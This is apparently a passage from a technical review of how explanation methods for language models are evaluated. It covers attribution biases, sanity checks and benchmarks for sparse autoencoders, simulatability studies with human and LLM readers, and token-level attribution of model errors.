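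Across many such texts, an unbiased method should give its top score equally often to each position and each type of token. Kamp and colleagues measured how far six attribution methods depart from this pattern, on a scale from 0 (no departure) to 1. They trained each model ten times. The table shows averages over the six methods.

| Data | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Token type: BERT | Token type: ModernBERT |
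|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Commas and full stops | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Position bias varied widely between methods. On commas and full stops with ModernBERT, it was 0.66 for plain gradients, which strongly favored the first token, and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. When Kamp and colleagues checked comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the punctuation data, neither showed such differences. Both stayed close to zero for every method, because deleting a token hardly changes the output of a model that has learned nothing.

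The biases were smaller on a task the models could solve. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that each stated a cause, or three that stated none, in every possible order. BERT's attributions were slightly biased towards the last sentence. ModernBERT's bias was 0.01 to 0.03 on texts without causes but reached 0.11 for one method on texts with causes.

A method may favor the first token because the model responds more strongly to that position, in which case a faithful method should show the preference. But the model's behavior cannot explain why two methods applied to the same model have biases of 0.66 and 0.16.

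Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others had the largest position bias in all six combinations of model and artificial dataset. They cautiously suggest that outlying explanations are less reliable. I think this is weak evidence, because the result is partly to be expected. If most methods are close to an even distribution, the one that differs most from them will usually also be the least even.

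Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may make different comparisons, as occlusion and Shapley values do for "good". Madsen and colleagues make a related objection, that the early studies judged attention by its correlation with gradients when nobody had shown the gradients to be faithful. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right either, since they can share a misleading baseline or bias.

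Disagreement between methods is more informative when they should give the same answer. If two runs of KernelSHAP with the same target and the same replacement for missing words rank the words differently, the cause is too few samples or a software error. If two methods rank different words as most important to remove, removing each word in turn will show which ranking is right for that type of deletion.

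## Controlled tests of learned concepts

An attribution is fairly easy to check by removing words from the text. A concept that an algorithm has found in a model's activations is harder to check, because nobody has a list of the concepts the model uses. Researchers therefore test properties they can measure. A good dictionary, or set of learned concepts, should rebuild the activations accurately. A concept labelled "baseball" should be active on texts about baseball, and strengthening it (steering) should make the model write about baseball. If the concept reflects the model rather than an accident of the dictionary's training, it should also reappear when researchers train a second dictionary.

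Most of these tests concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Many of the results since 2025 are negative, although some are weaker than their headlines suggest.

### Rebuilding activations

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The Top-k type found 43% of the true directions, but the other three found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the true directions.

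How often this happens depends on the data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 768 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between the directions a Top-k SAE learned and the true ones was 0.98 with about 3,000 true directions, but 0.18 with about 12,000. Nobody knows which setting is closer to a real language model.

Low reconstruction error also does not determine which information a reconstruction preserves. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity while each preserves a property that the other partly loses. On GPT-2 small, a modified training objective reduced the discrepancy between linear probes on the reconstructed activations and probes on the originals by about 11%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

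### Simple baselines for detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on Google's Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from labels that a language model had given to SAE directions. One simpler method used the difference in mean activation between texts with and without the concept.

Wu and colleagues measured detection by how often a method scores a text with the concept above a text without it, where 0.5 is chance. Difference in means scored 0.942, and the SAE concept with the matching label scored 0.695. When they used labelled texts to choose the best SAE concept, the score rose to 0.917. The SAE dictionaries therefore usually contained a good detector, but it was often not the direction with the matching automatic label.

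For steering, a language model rated each generated text from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the user's instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a text with a zero on any of them gets 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, far above difference in means (0.239) and SAEs (0.165).

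Other researchers have reported similar results for detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that probes built on SAE concepts did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, even when data was scarce or some labels were wrong. A ready-made dictionary might have been expected to help in those conditions.

### A reply with different labels

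Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because of its automatic labels. They replaced these labels with tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each SAE concept, they measured how often it was active in a post and found the tag that this frequency best predicted. They discarded rare tags, as well as concepts with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

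To steer, they set a concept's coefficient $u_k$ to a fixed value $\alpha$ at every token and added back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild. The activation $a$ therefore changes only along the concept's direction $w_k$:

$$a \;\to\; a + (\alpha - u_k)\,w_k$$

On several of the 11 Stack Exchange sites, the steering scores came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but remained below those for prompting. The concepts Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than randomly chosen ones even under their old automatic labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better concepts rather than renaming them.

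Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with AxBench's published figures for LoRA and the other methods, but those figures came from different concepts, so the comparison is not direct. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all concepts, whereas the AxBench paper describes choosing one for each. Their study is good evidence that some SAE concepts steer well, but it does not show that SAEs beat difference in means on the same concepts. It also used labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

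### SAEs with random parts

A good benchmark score is informative only if a dictionary that has learned little would score badly. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether it would by training SAEs with restricted learning. In one version, the concept directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting point. In a third, the encoder weights, which determine when each concept is active, stayed random.

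The table shows scores on two tests from SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE benchmarks, averaged over three training runs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing picks the single concept that best separates labelled texts, for example by profession or sentiment, and measures its accuracy on new texts. Causal editing replaces some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

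| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random version matches trained SAEs on both sparse probing and causal editing, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random versions match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. But the differences were usually small, which is a problem for tests meant to show that an SAE has found real concepts.

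Only the version whose directions could move produced the match on causal editing, and that version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any other direction that training favours. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 lowers the second figure to about 0.3, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68, so this movement explains only part of the result.

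The causal editing score averages success at changing the country with success at leaving everything else unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma, trained and random SAEs all scored between 0.49 and 0.51, probably because none of the edits worked.

Automatic interpretability scores have the same weakness. To compute them, one language model describes a concept from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the concept. The average accuracy was 0.90 for a trained SAE and 0.88 for the version whose directions stayed close to their random initial values. With a random encoder, only about 30% of concepts scored above 0.7.

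### How a large dictionary scores well by chance

Random directions do well on sparse probing because the test uses the best of a very large number of directions. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 concepts, and each activation has 2,304 dimensions. A random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$ with the direction of a given concept, such as "the text is about a nurse". The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09.

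Suppose that texts about nurses differ from other texts by 10 units along the concept's direction, and that activations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A typical random direction then separates the two groups with 54% accuracy, and the best one with 67%. This accuracy carries over to new texts, so testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem. The chosen direction contains information about nurses only because so many directions were available, and it mostly measures something else.

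Causal editing gives a large dictionary a different advantage. The test transfers a learned set of coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and this set can be large. A dictionary can therefore pass if some combination of its directions captures the country, even if no single direction does.

### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Chanin tested SAEBench by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. Unlike in the earlier experiments, many of these directions formed hierarchies, in which a specific concept can be active only if a broader one is. Because the directions were known, Chanin could calculate each SAE's quality and check whether the benchmark scores agreed with it.

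Spurious correlation removal was one of two benchmarks that did badly. It takes a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, deletes the SAE concepts most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. With the usual 10 concepts deleted, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored better than a perfect dictionary made from the true directions. With 500 deleted, the correlation between the benchmark's scores and the SAEs' true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

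Targeted probe perturbation deletes the concepts that most affect a probe for one class, such as one profession, and checks that probes for other classes still work. At the usual setting, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality. When 500 concepts were deleted on Gemma 2 2B, scores on both benchmarks also fell as training went on. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on most tasks that involved directions the SAEs should have learned. This is compatible with the success of random dictionaries, because a test can rank trained SAEs roughly correctly and still give a high score to one that has learned little. The score is therefore more useful for comparing SAEs than for judging one on its own.

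Small score differences are also unreliable. When Chanin repeated single-concept probing on the same Gemma SAE with different random seeds, two single results had to differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable, so a gap between 0.72 and 0.69 could be noise. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 lowered this threshold to 0.004. Even so, most benchmarks could not reliably separate close variants of one SAE design. Chanin could not check automatic interpretability scores or causal editing against known directions, because both require real language.

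### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each concept in one SAE with a concept in the other to make the matches as similar as possible overall. They counted two matched concepts as the same if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

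The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 concepts on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% of about 131,000 concepts on Llama 3 8B. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the older ReLU design were more stable than Top-k SAEs. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the concepts in a dictionary appeared in no other run.

Chance cannot explain the concepts that do recur. If two dictionaries each held 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions, a direction in one would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with its closest match in the other. Recurrence is therefore less likely to happen by accident than a good probing score. However, it may reflect regularities in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs extracted concepts even from transformers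 with random weights.

A concept found in only one of two SAEs can still be meaningful. One SAE had a concept for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations with 87% accuracy. The concept paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up the activations but does not list every concept a model uses.

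### A more consistent dictionary

Choi and colleagues suspect that the encoder causes some of this instability. An SAE's encoder estimates all the coefficients in a single step, and its errors distort the directions during training. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the non-negative coefficients that minimise the vanilla SAE's objective, which is the squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients' sum. It then recalculates the nonzero coefficients without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small, and updates the directions. A further penalty makes nearly identical directions less likely to be active together.

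On two small language models and two vision models, ConSDL's matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% above the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% above the best of them. The correlation between matched coefficients was 0.78, which was 35.9% above the average and 13.3% above the best design on that measure. ConSDL's concepts were about as good at sparse probing as those of other SAEs, and training took more computation.

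Consistent concepts can still be redundant or uninformative. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL was slightly more consistent on Pythia, but the dictionary contained 3,191 duplicates. A perfectly reproducible method can also be uninformative, as with the ICA concepts for news articles, which barely helped a language model predict the classifier's output. The strongest argument for measuring consistency is its correlation of 0.90 with finding the true directions in the artificial data. Choi and colleagues have not tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters.

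### Which uses and scores hold up

If labelled texts are available, difference in means is better for detecting a known concept, because it is simpler than an SAE and slightly more accurate, even when the labels are used to choose the SAE concept. Prompting works best for making a model write about a topic. Steering is more useful for checking a concept's label. If strengthening a concept labelled "baseball" produces text about cooking, the label does not describe the concept's effect on the output.

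SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. These concepts should be treated as suggestions and checked by testing them on new texts, altering them, and training a second SAE. A concept that passes all three checks is a reasonable candidate for something the model represents, although its description may still not help a reader. An auditor who does not find a concept in one SAE should not conclude that the model lacks it, since another training run might have found it.

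Researchers should no longer treat variance explained and automatic interpretability scores as evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. They should not use spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation even to compare SAEs. Sparse probing and causal editing can still be informative if researchers report how much an SAE outperforms SAEs with random parts trained on the same data, averaged over several runs.

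## Studies with human readers and with language models in their place

A faithful explanation is of little use to people who misread it or learn nothing from it. Researchers can test whether explanations help by measuring simulatability, which is how well someone who has received explanations can predict the model's outputs on new inputs.

### Why readers get no explanation of the test input

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two kinds of simulatability test. In a forward test, people study some inputs with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict the model's output for other inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see an input with its prediction and explanation, then predict the model's output for an edited version of that input.

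In both tests, people predict the model's output for an input without seeing an explanation of that input, because the explanation could give away the answer. If every highlighted word in a review counts towards "positive", a reader can copy the label without learning anything about the model.

Readers can also predict a model's outputs well by doing its task themselves. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier was 81% accurate, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would match it 81% of the time. They therefore chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half. They also measured how well people predicted the model before seeing any explanations.

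### Little measurable help with text

In this study, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers. Some worked with film reviews and a recurrent network, others with census records and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a condition that nearly guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of a certain word. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. Prototype uses a separate network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, so it is not strictly post-hoc. Composite combines LIME with these three. The table shows the change in people's accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and their ratings of how well the explanations showed the model's reasons.

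| Method | Change, film reviews | Change, income | Rating, film reviews (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.45 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 4.47 |

No method clearly helped with film reviews, where people's accuracy started at about 63%, but the confidence intervals don't rule out a gain of ten points. LIME helped with the income data, and when Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. These were the only two of 20 comparisons that were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. In the forward test, people studied the same examples twice, the second time with explanations, so part of any gain may come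 from seeing the examples again.

In one counterfactual item, the original review called a film "bittersweet", and the model classified the review as positive. The edited version replaced three words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary", and the prediction changed to negative. LIME had given those three words weights below 0.04 and attributed most of the original prediction to its constant term of 0.91, so its explanation gave readers no reason to expect a change. Across all methods, people gave only 7 correct answers out of 13 after seeing the explanations.

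### How people misread highlighted words

Part of the problem may be how importance scores are displayed. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short reviews each, with words shaded in red according to their supposed importance to a model. The scores were random. People rated one word per review for its importance to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

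The shading had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. However, people also rated words as more important when they were longer (up to about eight letters), expressed strong sentiment or appeared in short sentences. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would matter. Even when an explanation is faithful, readers may discount the scores that would reveal a model's reliance on strange cues.

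Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and Integrated Gradients scores for a real sentiment model. Word length was the only irrelevant factor that affected the results in all three studies. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, probably because a long word no longer produced a larger coloured area.

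Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found the word-length effect again with 100 new participants, using both random scores and SHAP values. They also found that the shading of "New" can change how important "York" seems. This second result is less certain. With random scores, a word seemed more important when the word before it in the same phrase had darker shading, but with SHAP values the effect within phrases came from the word after it.

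### Satisfaction is a different measurement

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for their predictions of the model's output, though they are much easier to collect. On film reviews, Hase and Bansal's participants rated LIME highest, although it raised their accuracy by only one percentage point. Across all the methods, higher ratings were not reliably associated with correct predictions. For film reviews, the estimated effect on accuracy of raising a rating from 4 to 5 was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

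Many newer evaluations still rely on ratings. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present FeatureSHAP, which computes Shapley values for whole requirements in a prompt or for blocks of code. They asked 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students and 7 industry professionals, to rate six explanations each. The median ratings for faithfulness and usefulness were 4 out of 5.

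Vitale and colleagues' survey did not measure any decisions, though they conclude that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners make more informed ones. They asked whether the highlighting would help people accept, modify or reject the model's output, and they had no comparison group that saw different highlighting or none. To assess faithfulness, they asked participants whether they agreed that the highlighted parts were the most important to the model. Participants could not know this, so their answers measure plausibility. One participant warned that people might mistakenly accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the others. A performance test could have measured this risk.

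In *CafGa* (2025), participants chose the most helpful of three attributions: one made by a person with the CafGa tool, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP. Such a choice shows which explanation people prefer, but they may prefer the one that matches how they would have judged the text themselves.

### When the model writes the explanation

Most recent studies with human participants concern explanations that a language model writes about its own answers, rather than attributions or concept explanations, but they raise the same questions about what readers learn. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a modified version. With GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to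 63.4%.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, whose accuracy rose by about 15 and 31 percentage points with explanations. The scoring may account for part of this difference from people. On one set of questions, the weaker model got 40.5% right without explanations, which is worse than guessing. The models could decline to answer, so the score probably counted refusals as errors, and explanations may have raised accuracy partly by making the models more willing to guess. Even so, the result is a reason not to use a language model to estimate how much an explanation would help a person.

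Other recent studies deal differently with readers who can do the task themselves. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 students each used one of four display formats to look for planted errors in solutions to grade-school maths problems. This can show which format makes errors easiest to find, but the students could have solved the problems without help. To avoid this problem, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) aims for participants who know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer.

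*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured performance separately from perceptions. It recorded how often people correctly judged an answer as right or wrong, and how often their feedback led the model to correct a wrong one. The researchers excluded 36 participants who repeatedly copied text from the questions or answers, as a precaution against the use of outside tools. Without such checks, some responses in an online study of human readers may come from chatbots.

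### ConSim: a language model as the reader

Studies with people are usually too small to compare many explanation methods. An early alternative was to train a machine-learning model to take the reader's place. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that, on the income data, LIME, Anchor and no explanation came out in the same order for this model as for Hase and Bansal's participants. After 16 training examples, the model's accuracy was 94% with LIME, 89% with Anchor and 82% with no explanation, compared with 82%, 76% and 71% for people.

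ConSim applies the test to concept explanations, using a general language model in place of the reader. The language model first receives a description of the classification task, sometimes with the most important concepts for each class. It may then receive 20 texts and the classifier's predictions for them, with or without the concepts that contributed to each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier mislabels half of the 40 texts.

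Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in place of human readers and ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, concept method, prompt and other settings for about $7. Because scores from different settings are not comparable, they compared the methods within each setting and ranked each one by how many others it matched or beat in at least half of the settings.

NMF came first, and SAEs and ICA tied for second. Using individual neurons as concepts came fourth and giving no explanation came fifth, ahead of PCA and SVD. NMF also came first in a smaller experiment with two Gemini models. However, NMF needs non-negative activations, so it was tested only on classifiers that Poché and colleagues had specially trained to produce them.

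When the language model standing in for a human reader could see the real class names, explanations made no significant difference, and Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was ignoring the concepts. Explanations clearly helped only when the prompts replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues also acknowledged that there was no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

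### The replication

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026), a replication by an overlapping team, developed this suspicion into a detailed criticism. It used new classifiers, six datasets and Qwen-3.5-9B as the main stand-in for human readers. It also tested attributions and rationales (justifications written by a language model).

With visible class names, concepts typically improved the predictions of Qwen and two other stand-ins, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, by one to three percentage points. LIME attributions significantly helped only Qwen, and rationales significantly helped none of the three. A fourth stand-in, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. None of the 45 comparisons between ten attribution methods showed a significant difference, even though these methods can give the same word opposite signs.

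The likely reason is that the stand-in often classifies the text instead of predicting the classifier's output. On IMDB film reviews, the stand-ins chose the correct label more than 90% of the time when they saw neither examples nor explanations. They agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the texts, about the rate expected if the classifier is wrong on half the texts and the reader labels them all correctly. Telling Qwen to imitate another classifier generally lowered its scores.

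On several other datasets, a stand-in that was given only the task and the class names scored above 70%. Always giving the correct label would score 50%, so the stand-in must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Some texts probably mislead both models or are mislabeled in the dataset. Either way, a high score does not show that the stand-in learned anything from an explanation.

The content of the concepts sometimes made no difference to the score. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, the leading SAE concept for dentists had top words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The leading SVD concept had "Scholarship" and "Professor", and counted as evidence against that class. The language model standing in for human readers scored 71.2% on average with either method.

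Hiding the class names prevents the stand-in from simply solving the task, but it also lets an explanation score well by revealing those names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is just the name of a class. Its explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon", which reveals what the hidden label means but not how the classifier reaches its predictions. This baseline beat SAEs, the best concept method, by 2.2 percentage points, and it beat giving no explanation by 13.8 points. When the class names were visible, it differed from giving no explanation by only 0.2 points.

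Removing class names from the explanations would not fully solve the problem, because "teeth" gives away the dentist class almost as clearly as "dentist" does. Poché and colleagues recommend the following for future tests:

- Include more texts that the classifier gets wrong, since these distinguish predicting the classifier from solving the task.
- Compare every method with a baseline that only reveals the labels.
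- Use several stand-ins, preferably stronger ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the stand-in cannot easily solve on its own.

Results on GoEmotions, a dataset with closely related emotions such as anger and annoyance, support the last recommendation. The stand-ins did worse on this dataset without help, and it was where explanations helped most clearly. All the stand-ins in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

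### What remains of ConSim's ranking

The replication of the original prompts produced broadly the same ranking, with SAEs, ICA and Semi-NMF again above no explanation and PCA and SVD still near the bottom. It did not test whether NMF would again come first, because the new classifiers had negative activations and Poché and colleagues used Semi-NMF instead. SAEs now came first, but with visible class names they led every other concept method by less than two percentage points on average.

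Most of the difference between methods in ConSim came from prompts that hid the class names, where a method can score well by finding concepts whose top words identify the classes. This may explain why SAEs do better than SVD, but their higher scores are not evidence that they better describe how a classifier reaches its predictions, especially when it makes mistakes. ConSim's ranking is therefore a weak reason to choose NMF or an SAE. A small ConSim gain is also weak evidence that concepts are hard to understand. In the Interpreto tutorial on news articles, for example, the ICA concepts barely raised the score, perhaps because they were unclear or perhaps because the stand-in model did not use them.

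## Case studies of failures and audits

Someone debugging a model needs an explanation that reveals what went wrong in a particular case, whatever the method's average score on a benchmark. Case studies can show that a method sometimes finds a real fault, but they rarely show how often it misses one or suggests a false one, because researchers choose the cases and usually know what the model should have done before they look at the explanation.

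### From a wrong answer to a wrong token

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explained language models' mistakes on four standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected the answer. They then used AttnLRP to divide the difference between the two tokens' logits among the earlier tokens. Earlier tokens with positive scores favoured the mistake, and those with negative scores favoured the alternative.

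Four large language models proposed which token was the first wrong one, and people checked the proposals. An alternative token qualified only if the model recovered when the alternative replaced the wrong token. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, making the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable, because smaller gaps can result from rounding.

| Benchmark | Task | Average prompt (tokens) | Failures | With a usable token pair |
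|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions about form | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | using apps and tools in a simulated environment | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics problems | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about 196 of the 926 failures had a usable pair. On IFEval and GAIA2, Tan and colleagues discarded about two thirds of the failures because they found no token that would have corrected the answer. On EvalPlus, they often could not tell where the answer first went wrong. A model that lacks a skill, or whose answer goes wrong gradually, does not fail at a single token, so the results cover the failures that suit the method best. The models were also small. Most of the examples come from Qwen3-0.6B, and those on GAIA2 come from Qwen3-4B.

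### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt asks for a Shakespearean-style itinerary for a trip to Japan and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then adds a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the prompt should make the comma less likely, but its attribution score is not negative. In Qwen3-4B, the same word gets a clearly negative score. Tan and colleagues conclude that the smaller model gave too little weight to the instruction.

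A programming example shows the opposite problem. The model has to write code that lists the even digits between $a$ and $b$, and one example in the prompt has $a$ larger than $b$. The code should therefore count from the smaller number, but Qwen3-0.6B's code counts from $a$. The token "(a" in the function's first line gets a high positive score, and Qwen3-8B relies on it much less. The smaller model probably copied a familiar pattern instead of using the example.

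### How often the scores explained the mistake

Two annotators sorted the cases into three groups. In the first, the token scores revealed the problem. In the second, the problem was visible only in an attribution graph, which also shows how influence passes between tokens from layer to layer. Neither method explained the cases in the third group.

The token scores were enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. In an analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, they were enough in 34. The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. This was the only problem in 14 of 20 IFEval cases, and in another 5 the model also gave too much weight to irrelevant tokens.

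Errors in mathematics were harder to explain. The annotators classified the type of error only for explained cases. In one round of labelling, they did so for 18 of 21 cases from IFEval but only 5 of 16 from MATH. In one of the unexplained cases, Qwen3-0.6B gave $1.0175^{20}$ as 1.40 instead of 1.41. Attribution can show which earlier tokens influenced the last digit, but not how the model calculated the power. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining the calculation would require tracing individual neurons.

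The groups depend heavily on the annotators' judgement. The two annotators put 47% to 71% of the cases in the same group before they discussed the definitions, depending on the benchmark. Agreement later rose to 88%, but Tan and colleagues report this figure only for EvalPlus.

A bigger problem is that the annotators knew the right token when they read the scores. Knowing that an answer is wrong makes it easy to find a neglected keyword. To measure how often this diagnosis is a false alarm, annotators would have to read scores for right and wrong answers without knowing which were which.

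### Following one mistake through the layers

An attribution graph has a node for each token at each layer. Let $h_i$ be the activation of token $i$ in one layer and $h'_j$ the activation of token $j$ in a later layer. The influence of the first on the second is

$$A_{ji} = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial\,(h'_j \cdot g_j)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to $h'_j$, treated as a fixed number for each dimension. All the gradients follow AttnLRP's rules.

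Each later activation needs its own backward pass, so Tan and colleagues process several activations at once. On Qwen3-0.6B, batches of 16 cut the time for a 252-token text from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds. For 1,508 tokens, the best batch size cut it only from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds, so the speedup is smaller for the long prompts that motivated the method.

In one example, the prompt is a request for two product names, followed by the instruction "First repeat the request above word for word". Qwen3-0.6B repeats the request correctly. It should then give the first product name, starting with a double angle bracket, but it writes "First" instead. The logit for "First" is 5.25 higher than the logit for the bracket, which makes "First" about 190 times as probable.

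In the graph, the two candidates' scores rise at similar rates until layer 16, where the bracket's score jumps from 6.7 to 14.0 and passes that of "First". In later layers, "First" receives three more large contributions and the bracket only two, so "First" finishes with the higher score.

The model probably just kept copying the prompt, since "First" is the next word after the request and has a large positive token score. Tan and colleagues present this as a case that token scores barely explain and the graph does. The graph shows when the wrong token overtook the correct one, but it does not explain why the model failed to stop, which is what a developer would want to fix.

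Tan and colleagues also looked for recurring types of failure in the structure of 23 graphs. They grouped the graphs once by how the scores built up across layers and once by where the scores came from. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, so failures probably can't yet be diagnosed automatically from a graph's structure.

### Masking two tokens

To check the scores without annotators, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures from all four benchmarks and masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first.

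| Method | Tokens masked on average | Mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP, attention held constant | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is good evidence that the highest-scoring tokens supported the mistake, and that both forms of LRP find such tokens better than the gradient does. It is weaker evidence that masking corrects the answer, because the test counts any change in the model's top prediction as a success, even to another wrong token. The test also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen tokens.

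The masking test does not support the most common diagnosis, that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens. Masking removes tokens that favoured the mistake, but a neglected instruction did not favour it. A direct test would make the instruction more prominent, for example by repeating it just before the answer, and check whether the comma disappears. Tan and colleagues recommend using the scores to revise prompts, but they tested only masking.

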